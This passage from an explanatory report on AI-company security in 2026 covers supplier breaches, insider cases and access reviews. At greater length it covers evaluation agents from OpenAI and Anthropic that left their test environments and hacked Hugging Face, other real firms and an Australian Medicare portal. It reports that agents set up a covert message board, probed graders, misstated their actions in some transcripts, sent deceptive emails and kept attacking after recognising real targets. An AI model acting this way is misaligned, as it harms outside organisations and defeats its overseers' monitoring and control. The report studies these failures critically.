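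Outsiders can be fairly confident about what the two companies agree on, because their interests conflict. Both say that Cathedral got into internal systems through suppliers' software, and neither claims that Cathedral reached weights or source code. Stamos is the most useful other witness, since he examined the findings and works for neither company. He called the discovery a big one and said that Anthropic could have done much better. However, he was judging Cathedral's findings, and there is no published report that he saw Anthropic's logs.

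The biggest gap in Anthropic's reply concerns Slack. The company denied that Cathedral reached weights, source code or customers' conversations, but the published accounts contain no such denial for staff messages or meeting transcripts. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the categories of data Cathedral listed. If Cathedral's agents could read discussions of how Anthropic builds its models, they were close to its algorithmic secrets, even without reaching the source code.

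Whether Cathedral exaggerated the danger, as Anthropic says, matters for the same reason. An unnamed senior Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. TechRadar objects that a firm with Cathedral's founders and money is hardly a bunch of kids. But China's intelligence services have far more people and money than Cathedral, so the official's conclusion is still reasonable.

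It is less clear what a spy would have gained. Salaries and job offers would help a spy choose which employees to bribe or lure away, and Anthropic tells investors that outsiders could pressure its staff to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Slack messages may have been more useful, depending on which channels the agents could open. Anthropic knows which ones or could find out, but until it says, its claim of exaggeration is unsupported.

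Its statement about timing is ambiguous too. "The same day" could mean the day the monitoring raised an alert or the day Cathedral sent its report. Anthropic either shut the intruders out within hours of noticing them, or had a warning and left them inside until Cathedral's report arrived. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) stresses that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping one, and that the agents had enough time to reach salaries and transcripts either way. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by publishing the times of the alert, the report and the cut-off. Even so, it has said more about detection than OpenAI has about the Hacktron intrusion.

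### What good supplier governance would require

Supplier governance starts with an inventory: a list of every supplier, what its staff and software can reach, and which employee is responsible for it. Employees often connect a useful tool without telling anyone, and access reviewers can't remove a connection that isn't on the list. The October case was a test of Anthropic's inventory, since Cathedral's agents presumably had to work out which outside programs the company used. Anthropic switched off the affected services once it knew about the flaws, so it could at least locate those, but nobody outside the company knows how complete its list was beforehand.

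A company can't give orders to another firm's staff, so its next protection is the contract. A good contract obliges the supplier to report a breach within a fixed time, forbids the supplier's staff to share accounts, lets the customer inspect the supplier's security, and extends the same duties to the supplier's own suppliers. In the April case, the contractor's employee presumably broke some rule by letting friends in, and the Mercor breach exposed details about Anthropic that had nothing to do with the contractor. Anthropic has not disclosed the contract terms in either case. Contracts also have to cover suppliers who do more technical work. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a single outside partner built all four of the security tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. But a contract mostly helps after the damage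 is done, by settling who has to pay for it.

Scoped credentials might have prevented more harm than any other control in both cases. They apply least privilege to suppliers, so that a payroll program, for example, can read the staff list but not the staff's messages. In April, a login limited to the models the contractor's work required would have made the guessed address useless. In October, narrower connections might have confined Cathedral's agents to the program they had broken into. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with", and that no amount of in-house engineering changes this. He is right that a company can't repair its suppliers' software, but it can limit what a weak supplier can expose.

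For this reason, researchers cited by TRT Haber were only partly fair to Anthropic when they called the October case a lapse in basic hygiene. The services stayed off until the suppliers had confirmed their fixes, which suggests that no fix existed before Cathedral's report and that Anthropic had no update to install. But Anthropic had either decided what those programs could reach or let someone else decide without asking it.

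A company also has to close a contractor's account when a project finishes and be able to cut off a supplier within minutes in an emergency. Anthropic handled emergency removal much better in October, when it ended Cathedral's access on the day of the alert or the report, than in April, when the group's access still worked as Bloomberg was preparing its story. The published accounts don't describe how Anthropic handles routine removal. It is also unclear how anyone checked the October repairs. Anthropic turned the services back on after the suppliers confirmed the fixes, and Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification that the routes are closed. Fredde works in marketing at the security firm, but his advice is good because the same suppliers had failed to find the flaws earlier.

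Monitoring is harder with suppliers than with a company's own systems because some of the records are on the supplier's machines. A developer needs a contract that lets it see those records, and then somebody has to read them. Anthropic's monitoring apparently missed the Discord group for two weeks and caught part of Cathedral's activity. The monitoring may have improved, or agents searching quickly for flaws may just be easier to notice than a few people asking for websites.

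Infobae describes each AI developer as two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that pays salaries and chats on Slack with the same tools as any ordinary business. It argues that the second company stays weak because securing the sales software takes time away from building the next model. This is partly right, but the two companies share their staff, and the people who build the models discuss them on Slack too. Anthropic could move its most sensitive research discussions to a system that no outside software can reach. Researchers would lose conveniences such as automatic meeting notes and searchable chats, and they would probably complain, but that seems worth accepting to protect Anthropic's training methods from attackers who want them.

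## Employee warnings and an arrest at OpenAI: who can read what inside the company

An intruder who takes over an employee's account, or an employee who turns against the company, can do more damage the more the company lets its staff read. Outsiders know more about staff access at OpenAI than at its rivals because people with inside knowledge of the company have talked to reporters and one of its former engineers is awaiting trial.

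### What staff warned about

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. According to the Reuters investigation, published in November 2026 and carried in full by NDTV, staff worried that too many people had access to too much information. Most of the code was in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's technology relatively easily. After raising their concerns, some thought that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

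Three people said OpenAI also had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, they said, and the company did not always check the modified versions for flaws.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the bluntest warning in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner then shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. If the hacker found the GPT-4 details in those channels, every employee could read them too, which supports Aschenbrenner's point.

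OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

In these answers, OpenAI describes the present and hardly disputes what the employees said about the past. It gave no dates for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they came before the Hacktron intrusion in July or because of it. Its answer about the monorepo is also hard to reconcile with what the Wall Street Journal's sources said about the algorithmic secrets in it. Both could be right if OpenAI counts only a few things as critical. Reuters' sources are anonymous too, and some may be describing OpenAI as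 it was when they left years ago.

The New York Times had better evidence for a narrower claim. Its September 29, 2026 story, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no protections. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

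The reporters saw the messages, so this account doesn't rest on memory alone. It still needs some caution, because any large company receives many internal warnings and the public mostly hears about the ones that came true. The Times also discloses in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the two employees had identified the activity that later went wrong, and the reported reply addressed the release date, not whether they were right.

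OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that staff have internal channels for safety concerns and that the company acted immediately on flaws reported by outside researchers. But Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security risks, describes a delay. His team found a flaw that let an intruder on a compromised device read a user's entire ChatGPT history. He says their report sat in the bug bounty program until he contacted friends at OpenAI and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. If a warning gets through only because the sender has friends at the company, that is a sign of a poor process, even if the people who respond are helpful.

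### The recorder behind the television

Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, went looking for information he had no right to. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence yet.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about September 28. Meetings in the room often covered research, product plans and dealings with governments. The room had no camera at the time, but others in the building had filmed the accused employee, Alfozan, near it almost a dozen times that month, according to The Times of Israel's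 *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

OpenAI called the device sophisticated. The complaint describes it as a microcontroller sold on Amazon for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Both descriptions may be fair, because prosecutors say someone used an AI chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's wife to ask how to make such a device record when people speak and encrypt what it stores. If that is what happened, an insider can now bug a meeting room without a spy agency's resources.

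The prosecutors also say that Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex. He allegedly asked it repeatedly about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and asked for related material such as Slack messages. Investigators also reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

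The published accounts describe the questions in more detail than the answers. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, and could have had an innocent interest in such meetings. But under least privilege, the tool should have refused to look up executives' travel for him unless his job involved those meetings.

OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, which is a good sign for its physical security. But prosecutors say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and had more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop. If they are right, the recording began well before September 28, and OpenAI missed it for weeks. No published account mentions an alert about his questions to Codex during that time.

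The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover what executives said in the room, which may have included algorithmic secrets.

As of late November 2026, Alfozan faces a single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because Alfozan might flee, then granted it on November 24 on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The defence's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which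 relays CNBC's reporting. At the hearing they said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Possessing such material doesn't prove theft, since an engineer may need some of it for work.

The trial is due to start on January 20, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Alfozan's motive is still unclear. In October, prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. The motive hardly matters for OpenAI's security, because even a curious tinkerer should not have been able to record its executives for weeks.

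### The conviction at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to NDTV. Google had hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its large models. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that, according to the March 2024 indictment, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered what prosecutors called the building blocks of those data centres, which include advanced chips and the software that assigns work to them, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024).

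For about five months of that period, Ding was working in China for another company while a colleague regularly scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were there. Google noticed only when he transferred a batch of files during a stay in China, roughly a year and a half after the first upload. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that Google learned, three days after he resigned, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up.

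Ding needed many of those files for his job, so even a strict access review would probably have let him keep his access. Google needed a control on copying, such as an alarm when someone sends confidential files to a personal account. The allegations against Alfozan differ because nobody had given him the right to attend those meetings. An access review could have limited what he could learn from Codex, but stopping the recorder required a locked door or a camera. Companies need to guard against both insiders who misuse their access and insiders who go beyond it.

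The Google case also shows that OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem. It is weak evidence about Google's security today, because the uploads ended in 2023 and Google has published no comparable account of its controls since. A Google spokesperson said in 2024 that the company believed the theft was an isolated incident.

### How an access review works

An access review has six steps:

1. Inventory: the company lists its systems and stores of data, and every person, supplier and program that can reach each one. AI assistants belong on the list too.
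2. Owner: each item gets one named employee who is accountable for it. If a whole department owns a folder, usually nobody checks it.
3. Need: the owner asks what current task each permission serves. "It might come in handy" is not a task.
4. Approval: someone other than the person asking grants the access, for a fixed period.
5. Log: the system records who opened what, and somebody reads the records.
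6. Removal: access ends on the agreed date or when the person changes jobs, and the owner tests that it really has ended.

Reviews often fail at the third step, because a manager who gets a list of 400 permissions will probably approve them all. The company can use the log to find permissions nobody has used for three months, remove them automatically, and make people request them again. This leaves the manager with a much shorter list.

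Suppose an engineer who maintains the payment system at an AI company asks the company's internal AI assistant how the research team made the newest model cheaper to train. The assistant searches the company's code, shared documents and chat messages, then writes a summary.

What the engineer learns depends first on whose permissions the assistant uses. If it has its own account that can read everything, it may answer from documents the engineer can't open, which defeats the limits on the engineer's account. Using the engineer's permissions is much safer, because the assistant can then find only what the engineer could already open, but that may still be too much. For example, the researchers may never have restricted their design document because nobody outside the team knew where it was. The assistant could find it within seconds without anyone breaking a rule.

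A working review would have caught this earlier. The inventory would have shown that the assistant could search the design document, and the head of the research team, who owns the document, would have limited it to people on the project. The assistant would then find nothing for the engineer. If the engineer had a good reason to ask, such as estimating next year's computing bill, the owner could send the one figure needed or approve two weeks of access. The log would record the question and the documents the assistant opened. One question is probably curiosity, but twenty in a week about other teams' projects should prompt a conversation. After the two weeks, the company has to delete the copies in the assistant's search index and the engineer's saved chats, or the assistant may keep using them to answer questions.

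### When hidden documents become easy to find

Many companies have relied, mostly unintentionally, on their documents being hard to find. Reuters' sources said that the density and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may have deterred some attackers in the past, but that AI agents can now sift through that amount of material. A snooping employee used to need a project's code name, a guess at the right folder and several evenings of reading, or had to ask a colleague, who might have wondered why. With an AI assistant, the employee only has to ask a question in plain words, and no colleague is involved who might become suspicious.

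The assistant can also combine details from separate documents. A chat message might mention a new source of training data, a settings file might show how much of it the team used, and a budget might reveal the length of the training run. Each looks harmless, so no owner restricts it, but together they may reveal a good part of the method. Reviewing documents one by one will miss this, so reviewers have to ask the assistant about the method themselves and check its answers.

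AI search does help defenders in one way, because a person's questions to an assistant often reveal more about what they want than a list of the files they opened. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case could describe his alleged questions in detail, presumably because the tool had kept them. OpenAI also says it used its own models to understand the recorder and identify the employee. But logs that investigators read only after an arrest can't protect what has already leaked, so a company would do better to restrict its sensitive documents before it connects an assistant to them.

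### Open research or compartments

A compartment is a set of documents and systems that only a named group can access. Compartments would have addressed many of the employees' complaints, but there is a serious case against using them.

AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work freely. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. A researcher who can read about another team's failed experiment won't spend a month repeating it. Openness can also help safety, because employees can warn about weak monitoring of model tests only if they can see how the tests run. A company that restricts what each team can see would probably hear fewer warnings.

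The other argument against tighter security is speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This pressure helps explain the companies' behaviour but does less to justify it, because a lead over foreign rivals is worth less if those rivals can read the research that produced it.

The best argument for limiting what each employee can read is that open internal access makes a company only as safe as its least trustworthy employee or most carelessly protected account. That risk grows as the company hires, because a few dozen colleagues may all know and trust each other, but thousands cannot.

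The two sides disagree less when the question is which documents to restrict. Free discussion helps most with general engineering, failed experiments and safety problems. It helps much less with the full training recipe of an unreleased model, which few people need, or with executives' travel plans, which hardly any engineer needs. A company can restrict documents like these and leave most other work open. It can also give a small safety and security team access to everything, so that someone can still notice trouble. Restricting only some documents would still slow some researchers down, but far fewer than restricting everything would.

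OpenAI hasn't said how many employees can open its separate repositories, and separating them does little to restrict access if most of the staff can read them.

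## Test environments that were not sealed: OpenAI, Anthropic and the firms their agents entered

OpenAI and Anthropic test how well a model can hack before they release it. In these cyber evaluations, an agent built on the model has to break into a target that exists only for the test. The company switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure what the model can do without them. If the test environment is connected to the internet, the agent can attack real firms. Agents from several developers did this in 2026. OpenAI traced the best-known attack to itself a week after it ended, and Anthropic found its earliest case about three months after it happened.

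### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into its production systems while working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's account at an unnamed storage service and a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data.

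OpenAI had several warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after heavy agent activity brought down an internal server that supplied the agents with software, responders found an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI rebuilt the server and removed a login that many agents shared. It restarted the cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the internet the next day.

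OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws, which excuses part of the technical failure but not the June 27 decision. By then, staff already knew that agents were misusing an internal service, and a pause would have meant losing only some testing time. The restart on July 7 was no better informed. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, although responders had come across it more than a week earlier.

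Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its research systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI made the case public on July 21.

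The alert that led OpenAI to the answer was about harm to OpenAI, and the company reports no alert about the attack on Hugging Face. The harm to OpenAI was also serious. On July 19 its agents gained full control of a cluster of research machines and obtained tokens for the service that stores its passwords, keys and other secrets, which few human insiders could have done in a day.

OpenAI took longer than it should have to shut the models down. By July 23, staff had reported that the family of research models behind most of the attack was no longer in use, but on July 29 they found another version running. OpenAI evidently had no complete list of where its most dangerous models were running.

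In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced agent activity to other sites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which the agents had edited almost 30 times from May to July. The agents' queries on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

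The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, so their account of what the agents did is strong evidence. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the task solutions, while the reviewers think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The reviewers also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small misstatements of what the agent had done, but OpenAI says no tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may keep a second, untouched record, but a company that relies on logs to supervise agents should say which logs those agents can alter.

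The review is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's security management. OpenAI chose the review period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs, so it was never meant to assess how staff handled the alerts.

METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the reviewers state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected some judgement calls in the drafting. CrowdStrike, a security firm, also checked key findings, but it was less independent because it was assisting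 OpenAI's lawyers.

### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look at its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic started the review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It notified the organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30.

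All six took place in environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two firms.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one firm's application.

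By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third. Stan reports that Anthropic has since notified everyone affected, and that a wider scan of 481 million transcripts found a fourth incident.

Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of looking, so the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed it, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, and someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of finding one of them. But the fault was in the connection, and a person who tried to open a public website from the test machines before the first run would presumably have noticed it.

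Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That view is mostly right, and it places responsibility on the people who managed the tests. But the models were a poor safeguard once the test setup had failed. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the target was real and carried on. Only the internal research model stopped because it recognised this, and it had already broken in by then.

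### Irregular and its other clients

Irregular, based in Tel Aviv and formerly called Pattern Labs, has clients including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It ran the test environments involved in incidents that all three disclosed within about a week, according to EDRM (2026). An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's case to the same fault Anthropic had described. OpenAI said on August 4 that its models, too, had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three developers compromised outside organisations.

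Irregular told Semafor that this was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues were still open. That distinguishes its cases from the attack on Hugging Face, but it also reflects poorly on Irregular, because it means the models needed no special skill to get out. In mid-August the firm published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which says that "a few interactions" had unintended internet access. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. Each developer can count only its own cases, so Irregular is in the best position to add them up, but it also has the most business to lose.

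An outside tester gives a developer more varied tests than its own staff could build, and an opinion from outside the company. But when three rivals use the same tester, its mistakes affect all of them. None of the three is known to have warned the others before July.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers, The Record reports. The institute is now building controls on when agents can go online and live monitoring to detect and block malicious activity, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

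There is little evidence about Google. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* lists Google among the companies that disclosed similar incidents, but doesn't describe the incidents. None of these accounts mentions xAI. Its tests may have been sealed, or it may never have searched its records as Anthropic did.

### Who was supposed to notice

Four questions show where the management of these tests broke down.

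| Case | Who owned the environment? | Who checked that it was isolated? | Who read the logs? | Who found the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI, which restarted the tests with a way out still open | OpenAI's security staff, after alerts | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Irregular | Neither firm did so adequately | Nobody thoroughly until Anthropic's review in July | Anthropic |
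| OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; both developers disclosed their cases in August |
| Google's models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic writes that carefully validating every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the fault sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have read the records more thoroughly. A "misunderstanding" about internet access suggests that each firm relied on the other to check. A contract could have prevented this by naming the person who had to test the connection and sign for it. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is the right attitude for a customer, because Irregular did not choose to run a hacking model without its safeguards.

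Staff at OpenAI did read the alerts, so the weak point was who had the authority to act on them. The company is now writing down who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With that rule in place, the people who investigated the June alert would have needed a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company is known to have tested that claim, and the June 27 alert shows that an early warning isn't enough.

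Setting aside the apparently impossible tasks before the run would also have removed much of the agents' incentive to cheat. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. OpenAI says these tasks were a significant reason why agents began to probe their surroundings.

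### The criticism and the companies' replies

Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in his field would see the failures as "sloppy". In a Bloomberg story published the day after Anthropic's disclosure, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that he compared the AI companies with ordinary security firms, which routinely test dangerous tools in closed environments and are expected to make sure the safeguards work. Martin said a security firm that made similar mistakes could have faced lawsuits and possibly action by regulators.

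The comparison is fair, since a developer testing a hacking model is doing the same kind of work with a more capable tool. "Sloppy" fits Anthropic's failure because nobody had noticed an open internet connection. OpenAI's isolation failure is more forgivable because the attacks used previously unknown flaws, but the company then handled its warnings badly.

Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, went further in the same story and called the breaches negligence, because neither company had initially detected them itself. The claim about detection is only partly true of OpenAI, whose staff noticed the agents in June but let the run continue, which is arguably worse than not noticing. Gregory Allen, a former defence official, argued that nobody knows how widespread such hacking by AI systems is, since Anthropic found its cases only because it started looking.

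Ollie Whitehouse, the current chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, was more restrained. He called the events a serious reminder of the risks and asked for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026).

Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg and OpenAI did not immediately reply, but both have since responded in their own publications. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which does not show whose agents had attacked whom. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thinks OpenAI tried and failed to present the incident as a success, according to Schneier on Security's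 *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He answered "God yes" when asked, in effect, whether the companies need better security.

In July, Anthropic promised broader monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigations and stricter checks on its suppliers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives a fuller account of both the Irregular incidents and the British test. By then Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Such steps set back a company in a race, so they are better evidence of serious intent than a promise, but they don't show that the environments are sealed now. Anthropic was also discussing an outside review with METR, including access to all the transcripts, which could provide better evidence.

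### Tens of thousands of "incidents"

In late September, unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, far more than any figure the companies had published. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) defines an incident broadly, as any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a safeguard, setting up a message board or trying to evade a monitor. The count includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any real-world harm.

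The figure is plausible, because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a small share of that is still a large number. Anthropic reports in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one experiment, where the task was designed to be impossible without leaving. The tens of thousands are not comparable with Anthropic's six runs, which were successful break-ins at real organisations, because the larger number includes attempts that never left a test machine.

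The count is better evidence of the companies' capacity to investigate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and the company paused training of its most capable models at about the same time. Staff sorting through thousands of harmless attempts may take weeks to reach the one that hit a real company, and until they do, that company may not know it needs to change its passwords.

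## The Australian government portal: how long disclosure takes and who must be told

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government in September. The damage seems to have been small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. He was angrier about the delay, which outsiders can now trace almost day by day.

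### From the break-in to the announcement

The best record of the incident is a set of almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time (June 18 in San Francisco).

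OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the model viewed unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patient records, and Albanese said in September that the evidence so far showed no wider break-in.

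OpenAI discovered the intrusion on August 11 while searching through billions of past test and training runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Its email to Services Australia arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. That was 83 days after the break-in, counted in either time zone. The press usually reports 84 days because it combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

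The email went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia opened it during a daily check the next afternoon. On September 15, the agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the break-in from New York on September 24, Australian time.

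Albanese called both the delay and the choice of inbox unacceptable. Although OpenAI's use of the inbox is partly defensible, since the agency set it up for security reports and ought to read it more than once a day, the company had more responsibility than an outsider reporting a flaw because its own model had broken in. It also had better contacts than a public inbox. HeadTopics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received any formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in at the time.

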